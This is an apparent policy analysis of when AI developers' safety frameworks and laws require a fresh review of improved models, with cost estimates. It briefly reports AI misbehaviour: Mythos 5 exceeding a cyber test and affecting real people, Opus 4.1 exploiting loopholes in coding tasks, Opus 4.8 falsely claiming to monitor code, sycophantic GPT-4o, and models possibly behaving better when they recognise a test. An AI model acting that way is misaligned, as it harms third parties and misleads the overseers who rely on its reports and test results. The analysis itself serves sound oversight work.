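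For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared internal test scores, training data and forecasts, and let METR interview its staff. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the main result, which was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration. The public can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

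An interval from 1.3 to 3 does not settle whether progress has doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agrees with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that the company had already crossed its threshold by then. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private version of Anthropic's report, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed in July.

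Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads the same findings differently. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation, and thinks that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. Cotra also argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in what researchers get done. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Progress comes from more computation and from better methods. If each contributed half of the old growth and computation keeps growing as before, methods have to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
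2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase between fourfold and ninefold.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas faster when progress speeds up, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. Cotra's estimate is about tenfold.

Anthropic's employees informally put the figure at about twelvefold. Its agreement with the tenfold estimate is encouraging but not strong evidence, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them, and the tenfold estimate would change a great deal if computation mattered more than labour. In another METR note, Thomas Kwa started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merge eight times as much code per day as before AI, and concluded only that coding agents alone had more than doubled what an individual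 researcher gets done.

On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus its determination that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the filing as saying that this determination was based on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what the company had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic's safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 had concluded, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. The two statements are consistent because the safety document covers a single model, while the prospectus concerns the direction of the whole company.

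A decision based on expectations can be made early enough to be useful. The filing describes much of the evidence as coming from "lagging indicators", meaning that by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark scores, the research behind it is already finished. Anthropic also admitted that it had previously noticed an acceleration only after it happened. But outsiders can't easily check an expectation, and the filing doesn't specify which future models the company has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

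This episode is a problem for any rule that assesses one version at a time, because Anthropic met a threshold in its own safety policy without finding that any single model had crossed it. Reviewing only released versions would also have missed some of the evidence. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are compatible with one jump at Mythos and otherwise steady progress, and that adding internal models raises the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times. Anthropic's *Risk Report* considers catastrophic harm from misalignment unlikely in customers' use of the models compared with use inside the company. If so, a review at release comes after the model has started its riskiest work.

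### Fewer mistakes per step, but more steps

Greater capability can also make a model safer when it acts alone. Much of the harm that AI agents do is accidental, and a more capable model should misread fewer instructions and make fewer careless errors. For example, Mythos 5 got some subtle instructions wrong in METR's tests, and a general capability gain might fix that.

The compounding formula supports this, up to a point. At 99 per cent accuracy per step, a 69-step task contains 0.69 mistakes on average, and at 99.5 per cent it contains half as many. But people tend to give better models longer tasks, and a 138-step task at the higher accuracy again contains 0.69 mistakes. A user who doubled the length of each task would see about as many mistakes per task as before, but would get twice as much done between mistakes.

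The total number of mistakes depends on how much work people hand over. If a new version makes half as many errors per step and people use it for three times as many steps, total errors rise by half. Each error may also do more harm on average, because someone who trusts an agent with a week of work will usually give it more access to files, accounts and money than someone who trusts it with an hour of work. So it's reasonable to expect a general capability gain to make a given task safer, but the new version won't necessarily cause less harm overall.

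### Changes in behaviour without a capability gain

The risk from deliberate or reckless actions depends on how often a model attempts something harmful and how often it succeeds. If each attempt by a new version is 10 per cent more likely to succeed, but the model makes 10 per cent fewer attempts, the expected number of successes falls by 1 per cent. A change in training can alter the number of attempts by far more than 10 per cent while leaving general test scores almost unchanged.

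In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable, to the point of endorsing users' doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI blamed changes in training, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. None of the tests it used to decide on releases measured flattery, and checking whether the new version was more capable would not have caught the problem. A model's behavior can also improve in one respect and worsen in another, as with Claude Opus 4.1, which refused more harmful requests but seemed more inclined to exploit loopholes.

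Mythos 5 provides a more serious example of bad behaviour that doesn't simply increase with capability. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a cybersecurity test by the UK's AISI in which the model had internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 11 to 35 per cent, so a developer would struggle to tell whether a slightly different version was better or worse.

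According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, and newer models behaved better. The two organisations disagree about whether the newer models behaved better because of their training or because they realised they were being tested. Better training would mean that a developer can reduce this risk even as its models become more capable. If the newer models had recognised the test, their better results would be weak evidence of how they behave in ordinary use.

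## When do company policies and laws require a new review?

Most existing rules base the need for a new review on how much a model has improved, how much time has passed, or both. They differ in which older model the developer compares the new one to, who decides whether the improvement is big enough, and whether the developer must then run new tests or only publish a new document.

### Anthropic's 2025 rule and Claude Opus 4.1

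Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had an unusually precise trigger for a full assessment. In the version that took effect in May 2025, a preliminary assessment first established whether each model was "notably more capable", which meant it had either a fourfold gain in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements. If it had neither, the policy stated that "no further testing is necessary", although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, could still order a full assessment.

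The two conditions covered different kinds of progress. Anthropic planned to track effective compute during pretraining, but that measure would have missed most of what a model gains from later training or better prompting. The company had no measure for those gains, so it counted months instead. It originally allowed three months between reviews, then extended the limit to six in October 2024 because frequent deadlines left its teams too little time for thorough testing.

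For a comprehensive assessment, Anthropic had to identify the most likely and most damaging routes to harm, then produce strong evidence that the model lacked the skills they required. Its testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using a version of the model without safety training. They also had to forecast how much the results might change before the next assessment. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided whether the model was far enough below the capability thresholds.

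Claude Opus 4.1 came out about 11 weeks after Opus 4, within the six-month limit. Anthropic stated that the model also fell short of the fourfold condition, but gave no figure for its effective compute. The 0.8-point gain in ECI score between the two models suggests roughly a 1.2-fold increase, so it would take around seven updates of that size to reach fourfold. At one update every 11 weeks, the third would pass the six-month limit, so a series of small updates would meet the time condition long before the compute condition.

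The other results of Anthropic's voluntary tests were as mixed as the software and virology scores. Opus 4.1 improved slightly on two of six computational biology tasks, but four remained below the level at which outside experts would start to worry. On AI research tasks, it sped up low-level code 58-fold (down from 73-fold for Opus 4) and the training of a language model 2.8-fold (down from 3-fold). Its compiler passed more of the basic tests (74 per cent, up from 64) but fewer of the advanced ones (7 per cent, down from 9).

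Anthropic also compared the behaviour of Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 by having an automated auditor hold 1,160 simulated conversations with each, mostly in extreme scenarios. In these conversations the models behaved very similarly, except that Opus 4.1 cooperated less with misuse. On coding problems that encourage cheating, Opus 4.1 exploited loopholes 12 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for Opus 4. In one training environment, Opus 4.1 had the lower rate, at 10 per cent compared with 15 per cent for Opus 4.

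These results support the rule in this case, since it predicted no important change and the tests found none. But Anthropic skipped its second set of AI research tasks and its staff survey, and the automated tests it relied on can miss real progress, as they did with Opus 4.5.

The 2025 rule combined two of the four positions on capability gains. A small gain did not count by itself, but accumulated gains did, because Anthropic compared each new model with the last one it had fully assessed. A footnote added part of the targeted view. It let the Responsible Scaling Officer limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase if a model was just below a capability threshold.

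### From required tests to periodic reports

Anthropic supplemented this rule before replacing it. At the launch of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explains in its log of policy changes that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so relied on more subjective judgement than the company would like. The company published the first such report, on Opus 4.6, on 10 February 2026. Under this commitment, a general capability gain was enough to require a review, but only of sabotage risk.

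Two weeks later, Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote the policy, presenting the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable. The company now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, rather than with each release, covering all its public models and some internal ones. If a new model is a large enough advance, the company must analyze its risks separately between reports.

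Anthropic has since reworded that requirement. The April 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* compared a new model with those in the latest Risk Report. Anthropic revised the comparison in May and kept the revision in version 3.4 of the policy (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Anthropic (2026) still listed that version as current on 2 December.

| Version | Models used for comparison | Trigger | What Anthropic must do |
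|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 (2.2) | The last model to undergo comprehensive assessment | Fourfold effective compute, or six months of improvements | Test comprehensively and decide whether safeguards are sufficient |
| April 2026 (3.1) | Models in the latest Risk Report | "Significantly more capable" | Publish how the model changes the Risk Report's analysis |
| July 2026 (3.4) | All models whose relevant risks Anthropic has publicly analysed | "Significantly more capable" | Publish an analysis of the model's risks |

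The change in the second column makes it easier for small gains to add up unnoticed. Suppose the latest Risk Report covers a model with a capability score of 150, and Anthropic then releases models scoring 153, 156 and 159, each with a system card (the safety document for a release) that analyses its risks. Under the April wording, Anthropic would have compared the model scoring 159 with the one scoring 150, a gap of 9 points. It now compares that model with the one scoring 156, a gap of 3. But the system cards provide some analysis of each step, and the next Risk Report must cover all three models whatever their scores.

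"Significantly" has no numerical definition, and Anthropic decides whether a model meets that standard. A capability gain also no longer triggers a specified set of tests. The 2025 policy listed what a comprehensive assessment had to establish, but the current one requires only a published analysis. Anthropic can still test thoroughly, and its Risk Reports must describe the evidence on each model they cover.

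Risk Reports can also leave a new model uncovered for months. Since July, each report has covered Anthropic's models as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If Anthropic released a slightly better model the day after that date and published its next report six months after the last, nearly seven months could pass before a Risk Report covered the model. Anthropic said it made the change because very recent developments had made thorough reports harder to produce.

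For models used only inside the company, the trigger is risk rather than general capability. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research that significantly exceed those of the models it has already analysed. This rule can cover a model that has become more dangerous without becoming much more capable. It applies only after Anthropic has assessed the risk, at least roughly.

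The internal trigger became more important in late 2026. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that chief executive Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The public trigger can't apply to a model that Anthropic doesn't release, so during the pause only the internal trigger and the regular Risk Reports cover the company's most advanced new models. The policy has stated explicitly since April that Anthropic may stop development or release in circumstances beyond those it lists, so the company could pause even if the policy didn't require it.

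Anthropic published a Risk Report under these rules in August 2026. Its chapter on misalignment focuses on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, and covers the company's other models in about a page. The policy allows Anthropic to analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. In its recommendations for the whole industry, the company also suggests that one analysis could cover a broad category of models, without a new one for each release.

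Outside review has a separate and much higher trigger. Anthropic must commission one when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and omits information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. A model is "highly capable" if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. GovAI, a research organisation, calls this a very high bar in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The definition is also awkward to apply to Anthropic's November announcement that it had met the threshold, because that decision was not about any one model.

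The 2026 policy therefore still treats small gains as unimportant by themselves. It addresses accumulated gains mainly through scheduled Risk Reports, which eventually cover every public model, even if none was a significant advance on its predecessor.

### Claude Opus 4.8 and the most capable model

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026, two days after it revised the comparison rule. The model did better than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, on nearly all of Anthropic's capability tests and became the most capable Claude model available to the public. But it was weaker overall than Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, concluded that the new model did not advance the capability frontier, and ran only automated chemical and biological tests on it.

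The argument is that Opus 4.8 can't enable much more harm than a stronger model that Anthropic has already tested with experts and human trials. That is a reasonable way to save work, but it holds only if the older model is at least as good at everything relevant to the harm in question. A higher average isn't enough. The automated biology tests gave these results:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
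|---|---|---|
| Long virology task, first version | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task, second version | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.470 | 0.574 |
| Pathogens for which DNA designs evaded screening, out of 10 | 7 | 0 |
| Predicting which virus shells assemble, from reasoning alone | 0.798 | 0.837 |
| Designing RNA sequences, median quality | 6.84 | 8.98 |
| Ranking RNA sequences, all | 0.786 | 0.768 |
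| Ranking RNA sequences, top 5 per cent only | −0.029 | 0.214 |

Opus 4.8 did better than Mythos Preview on two of the tests. Anthropic attributes the screening result mainly to an error in automated marking, which penalised Mythos Preview for a reasonable approach. On the RNA task, models predict how well each sequence will perform, and Opus 4.8 was slightly better at ranking the full set of sequences. But someone designing a sequence would make only the most promising candidates, so Anthropic also measured how well each model ranked the top 5 per cent, and Opus 4.8 did no better than chance.

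Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic disclosed the results that needed explaining. However, it introduced the second measure in the same document where it used that measure to set aside an inconvenient score. A developer that can choose new measures after seeing the results will often find one on which the new model is worse, so the case would be stronger if Anthropic had chosen the measures beforehand.

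The conclusion depended heavily on the choice of reference model. With its safeguards off, the new model was somewhat better than Opus 4.7, the previous public model, at most cyber tests. It was also moderately better at work relevant to autonomy risk, and Anthropic expected its chemical and biological risks without safeguards to match or exceed those of Opus 4.7. A review that used Opus 4.7 as its reference would therefore have found gains in several safety-relevant capabilities, while the comparison with Mythos Preview found none that Anthropic considered material.

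Comparing a public model with a restricted one also doesn't account for the difference in who can use them. Mythos Preview shows what Opus 4.8 is probably unable to do, but far more people can use Opus 4.8, including some who would misuse it. Anthropic addressed part of this difference by also examining how a misaligned public model could undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It relied on filters and other safeguards against misuse as well.

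Comparing capabilities can also miss changes in behaviour. Opus 4.8 was less reckless and more honest than Opus 4.7 in most tests, but it was easier to manipulate with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. Anthropic's safeguards closed that gap in practice. The company found these changes because it tested behaviour separately, which the capability rule alone would not have required.

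To assess autonomy risk, the company looked for failures in about 5,600 sessions in which its researchers had used the model, rather than running a new staff survey. In one session, Opus 4.8 repeatedly claimed to be monitoring code changes when nothing was running, even after the user had corrected it. Examples like this help show that the model couldn't replace a competent researcher, but they don't measure how much it speeds one up.

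### OpenAI and the dispute over GPT-4.1

The 2023 test version of OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, also had a numerical trigger, calling for new evaluations whenever effective compute more than doubled. The April 2025 version dropped this condition and instead covered any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold and create risks that existing safeguards did not address.

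That version covers, for example, every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as allowing them to fine-tune it. It also covers an incremental update if the update brings "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". The general test fits the targeted position because it depends on whether a gain could bring the model to a threshold. The example for incremental updates is closer to the view that small gains don't count.

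A developer has to measure an update's capabilities before it can know whether they have risen "unexpectedly", so the rule works only if OpenAI screens updates that it expects to be minor. The framework provides for automated tests that can run often, and for more intensive work if the results suggest that a model might have reached a threshold.

The release of GPT-4.1 had already shown that such definitions can determine whether a model gets a system card. OpenAI released the model to software developers on 14 April 2025, the day before it published the new framework. A spokesperson told the news site TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" and would not get a system card. Yet it was a large advance on GPT-4o, the general-purpose model it was meant to improve on, scoring 54.6 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified compared with GPT-4o's 33.2 per cent.

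Critics thought the gain itself called for a report. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, argued that the improvement made a safety report more important because a more sophisticated model could pose a higher risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that system cards, though voluntary, were the industry's main way of being open about safety testing.

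OpenAI gave a fuller defence in May, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said that the model introduced no new ways of interacting with a model and did not surpass o3 in intelligence. Anthropic later used the same reasoning for Opus 4.8. OpenAI had released o3 with a system card, so a weaker model arguably needed less scrutiny. But o3 came out two days after GPT-4.1, so the public had no assessment of o3 to rely on when GPT-4.1 was released.

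The security company SplxAI ran about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed from its instructions and allowed deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. Comparing GPT-4.1's intelligence with o3's could not rule out such changes in behaviour. However, the results don't show that GPT-4.1 was near a dangerous threshold. The criticism is therefore a stronger argument for publishing a short safety assessment than for giving GPT-4.1 every test that OpenAI gave o3.

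### Google DeepMind and Microsoft

Google DeepMind has also stopped using fixed numbers to decide when a model needs new tests. In its first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, the company aimed to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The September 2025 version requires a risk assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. Later versions of that model need another assessment only if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This is the commitment that *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticised.

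The company explains that a material change in capability may mean that the model's risks have changed or that the earlier case for accepting them no longer holds. It therefore accepts that a large general gain can count without proof that a particular dangerous skill has improved, but that small gains don't. Google DeepMind combines this with the targeted approach. It sets the alert levels for its early-warning tests below the capability thresholds, so that an alert should come before a model reaches a threshold.

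By the rough conversion used for Anthropic's rule, OpenAI's twofold condition would have allowed a gain of about 3 points on the ECI before requiring a new review, Anthropic's fourfold condition between 5 and 6, and Google DeepMind's sixfold condition 7. All three companies later replaced their number with a judgement about what is significant or material. Anthropic had acknowledged that measuring effective compute was an open research question. Judgement lets the companies consider evidence that a single number leaves out, but outsiders can no longer check whether an update should have led to a review.

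Microsoft uses general capability most directly. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) begins with a "leading indicator assessment", which uses benchmarks of general reasoning, science and mathematics, long documents, spatial understanding, planning and tool use, and software engineering. Microsoft regards these as precursors of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, which are help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations and advanced autonomy. It runs the assessment during pretraining, after pretraining and before release. If the results indicate frontier capabilities, Microsoft then assesses the model in more depth for the dangerous capabilities.

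This approach comes closer than the other companies' rules to treating every gain as relevant, at least when deciding whether to examine a model further. But a model that still scores below the frontier after a gain doesn't get a full review. The approach is better suited to picking out models that deserve attention than to comparing successive versions or finding a specialised model with modest general scores.

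### The European Union's code

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the EU's code, which combines several kinds of trigger for a new review. Meta refused to sign and must show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. Under Measure 1.2 of the code, a developer must complete a full review before it places a new model on the market, however small the advance. The difficult cases are new versions of a model that is already available, and new models that closely resemble an assessed one.

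Appendix 2 deals with resemblance. The developer first needs a "safe reference model", which is normally one that has been through the full process with a finding that its risks are acceptable. The developer must know enough about the model's design, capabilities and safeguards to make the comparison. A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if it meets all of these conditions in Appendix 2.2:

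1. The developer does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that harm.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference, such as in tools, behaviour or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

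The first half of the second condition matches the strictest of the four positions, because any real increase on any relevant benchmark would disqualify the model. The exception relaxes this considerably, but only for increases that are minor and also make no material difference to risk. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, a minor increase was acceptable without that second requirement, provided that six months had not passed.

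Opus 4.1 would have needed the exception if Opus 4 had been its reference model, and Anthropic could have argued that the increases were minor and mostly within the range of error. The exception is harder to apply to Opus 4.8, which scored lower than Mythos Preview on most of the biology tests but higher on two. Because the condition covers all relevant benchmarks, Anthropic would have had to justify disregarding those two scores.

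The exception is partly circular, because lightweight benchmarks are meant to save the developer from deeper testing, but sometimes only deeper testing can show that a small increase adds no material risk. The developer can reasonably make that judgement without deeper testing if the model is far from any dangerous threshold, but probably not if it is close to one. In practice, the exception therefore leads towards the targeted position. The appendix also requires a safety margin wide enough to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

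A model that qualifies as similarly safe must still go through the full review before it goes on sale. The main benefits of qualifying are that the developer doesn't have to bring in independent outside evaluators for that risk and can skip some regular updates. The appendix also appears to let such a model serve as the reference for the next one, as long as it has completed the full process. If so, a series of minor increases could add up to a large one.

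Measure 7.6 covers models already on the market. A developer must update its report to the regulator, and repeat the full review behind it, when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification for accepting the risks has been "materially undermined". This condition is very close to the definition of a risk-relevant change. One of the code's examples is a material change in the model's capabilities, such as from further training, new tools or more computation when it answers. If the developer made the change deliberately, it must finish the review before releasing the updated version.

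A general capability gain therefore counts under this clause if it is material and undermines the earlier justification. This is more likely when the developer argued that the model was incapable of causing the harm than when the developer relied on safeguards.

The same measure also requires a developer to send the regulator an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The developer is exempt if the model's capabilities, behaviour and tools have not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk. Even a minor capability gain rules out the first exemption, so the developer must then qualify for one of the others to avoid reporting. This rule reflects the accumulation position, because the six-month report covers gains that were too small to trigger a review when they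 happened.

The code sets the highest standard here, but its enforcement is recent. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of these models in August 2026. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring them into compliance.

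### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. The law classifies a model as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of its benchmark scores.

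SB 53 does not say how much modification is substantial, but it requires each large developer to explain in its published safety framework how it decides. One company could set a numerical limit on capability gains and another could count only new tools or uses, and both would comply with this part of the law. SB 53 therefore leaves each developer to choose among the four positions.

That choice has legal force because the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. A developer may change its framework but must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The risk of a penalty makes a vague trigger attractive, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to do a new review after every fourfold increase than a promise to do one after a significant change.

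A company's best-known safety policy may not be the one it is legally required to follow. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks. If it failed to follow its rule on "significantly more capable" models, it would breach its voluntary policy, but it would break California law only if its framework for that law contained the same commitment.

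An early dispute shows how much depends on a framework's wording. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards its framework required for a model with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied this and argued that the ambiguous passage required those safeguards only for models that could also act alone over long periods. The dispute was about which safeguards must follow a capability finding, but a promise to review "material" gains is at least as open to interpretation.

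The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 would have required large developers to review their safety protocols every year to account for changes in their models' capabilities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

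## What does it cost to review every improvement?

The usual reason given for not fully reviewing small updates is cost. This claim is hard to check because developers publish a lot about the results of their reviews but very little about what the reviews cost.

### What goes into a full review

Automated tests are the cheapest part of a review and the only part with detailed public prices. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median of about $800 for testing one AI agent on eight benchmarks. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* reports 21,730 test runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000 in total, or less than $2 a run. The project's shared software also cut evaluation time from weeks to hours.

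Some tests cost much more. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) gives a cost of $2,829 for running one frontier model once on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks. *EarlyEval* (2026) puts one pass of SWE-bench Verified at several hundred dollars, and one pass of a related test with images at over $2,200 for the most expensive of three models. Comparing two similar versions takes repeated passes, because a single pass is noisy. Ten passes of a $500 test on each version would cost $10,000, a negligible expense for a frontier developer.

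The parts that need people take longer:

| Part of the review | Published time |
|---|---|
| Automated comparison with an earlier model | Within days |
| Expert tests for specific dangerous skills | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Laboratory trial with novices | Eight weeks for the largest so far |
| Outside evaluation before release | From under a week to four weeks |
| Writing up and deciding | No figure |

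The Frontier Model Forum calls trials with people "extremely resource intensive" and doubts that developers can run one for every model. It suggests running them periodically to measure the risk from AI in general, then applying the results to representative models.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is more demanding. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, including time to design or adapt the tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The testers should have a relevant PhD, three years' experience in the field or something comparable. They should also have enough computing power and engineering support to repeat runs that go wrong. Unless an exemption applies, the developer must also bring in independent evaluators and give them similar resources.

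Outside evaluators often get much less time than that. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators testing Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 had only a week. METR had four weeks with GPT-5. Charnock and colleagues write that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find obvious problems but can't design new tests or rerun failed ones. Thorough reviews would therefore take longer than today's do.

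Developers don't appear to publish how many people work on a review, what they pay outside experts or how long the writing takes, so any estimate of the total cost has to rely on assumptions.

### One developer's year

By early December 2026, Anthropic had released at least ten models that year: Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Opus 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. This counts Fable and Mythos once where they share an underlying model, and includes Mythos Preview, which only selected partners could use. The count may be too low because it comes from scattered mentions. For example, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* mentions Fable 5.1 in mid-September, and Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a score for Fable 5.2 on 11 November.

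Ten full reviews at 20 business days each would take 200 business days. A working year has about 250, so one team could just about do them one after another. But releases bunch together, as when Opus 4.8 came out on 28 May and METR was testing Mythos 5 in June. If two models were ready on the same day, the second would wait 40 business days, or about two months, for its review to finish.

Reviewing in parallel limits the wait to 20 business days but requires more people. The EU's code names four risks that every developer must examine: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Suppose five people work on each risk for the full 20 days. Ten reviews would take 4,000 person-days, the work of about 18 full-time employees. If each employee cost $500,000 a year, the total would be $9 million, or $900,000 per review. That excludes computing power, outside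 evaluators and trials with people, so the true figure could be several times higher. Still, $9 million is less than 2 per cent of the revenue of a company that only just counts as large under California's law.

The delay may matter more to a developer than the money. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the best models gain 14 ECI points a year, so a wait of 20 business days would set a new model back about one point. The extra delay would be shorter than 20 days, because developers already do some of this testing before release.

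The burden grows quickly if "every improvement" includes updates that don't get a new name. A developer that improved its model every two weeks would need 26 reviews a year, or 520 business days of work, and would always have two under way.

### How often a fourfold rule would fire

A rule like Anthropic's old fourfold condition would require far fewer reviews. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, the time it takes to quadruple is

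months between reviews = 12 × ln 4 / ln g.

Ho and colleagues estimated that training methods become six times as efficient each year. If developers use a constant amount of computation, g is 6 and the rule requires a review about every nine months. If their computation grows fourfold a year, g is 24 and the rule requires a review about every five months.

Epoch's current figure for the growth in frontier training computation is fivefold a year, which shortens the second interval only from 5.2 to 4.9 months. The estimate of efficiency matters more, and it is much less certain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year and an 80 per cent range from twofold to fiftyfold:

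| Yearly gain in efficiency | Months between reviews, computation constant | Months between reviews, computation growing fivefold |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 24 | 7.2 |
| 6× | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| 10× | 7.2 | 4.3 |
| 50× | 4.3 | 3.0 |

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives an even higher estimate of 16 to 60 times a year. It tracks the model that reaches a given level of capability with the least computation. Such models may have learned from the outputs of stronger ones, so the estimate is probably a better measure of how fast followers catch up than of how fast the leaders advance.

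The last column may also overstate recent growth in computation. The forum post *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) cites a statement in Kaplan's article that Anthropic's frontier models mostly used no more than 10²⁶ operations, and often far fewer. A reply points out that the statement covers most of the year's Claude models, so Mythos and Fable could be exceptions. Epoch also notes that capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training computation.

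The ECI avoids the problem because it reflects both sources of progress. A fourfold gain is worth between 5 and 6 points, so at 14 points a year the rule would trigger a review about every five months. With the uncertainty in that conversion, the range is roughly three and a half to six months. This estimate isn't fully independent of the sixfold one, because the conversion comes from the same research, but it doesn't require knowing how much computation anyone used.

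All these intervals shrink when progress speeds up. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, as METR estimated, the interval falls from five months to two and a half, although the uncertainty in METR's estimate allows for anything from under two months to nearly four. At the central estimate, Anthropic would still do only about five full reviews a year, compared with ten if it reviewed every model. Its six-month condition would rarely have mattered at this pace, because the fourfold condition would nearly always have been met first.

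### Costs that don't show up in a budget

Waiting for a review can keep a less safe model in use, as a delay to Opus 4.1 would have done. Judging by Anthropic's tests, Opus 4 would have given about 15,000 more harmful responses than Opus 4.1 for every million rule-breaking requests that users sent in the meantime. The real number could be very different, because test requests are not a sample of what people send. Exempting safety fixes from review would not have helped, because the same version also included the capability gain.

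Reviews also compete for the same experts. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that money alone can't quickly produce more people able to test the best models, because the skills take years of professional practice. Suppose four developers each released ten models a year, and one outside organisation spent 20 business days on each. It would need 800 business days a year, so it would have to run at least three reviews at all times. Experts who spent a month on a minor update would be unavailable during that month to review the next Mythos.

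The shortage already affects testing. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers now get days with a new model instead of weeks, and researchers often share a single connection to the model and soon reach its usage limit. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because developing the necessary experiments would have taken too long. Requiring more reviews without finding more testers would probably make each review shallower. Anthropic has already lengthened its review interval for a similar reason.

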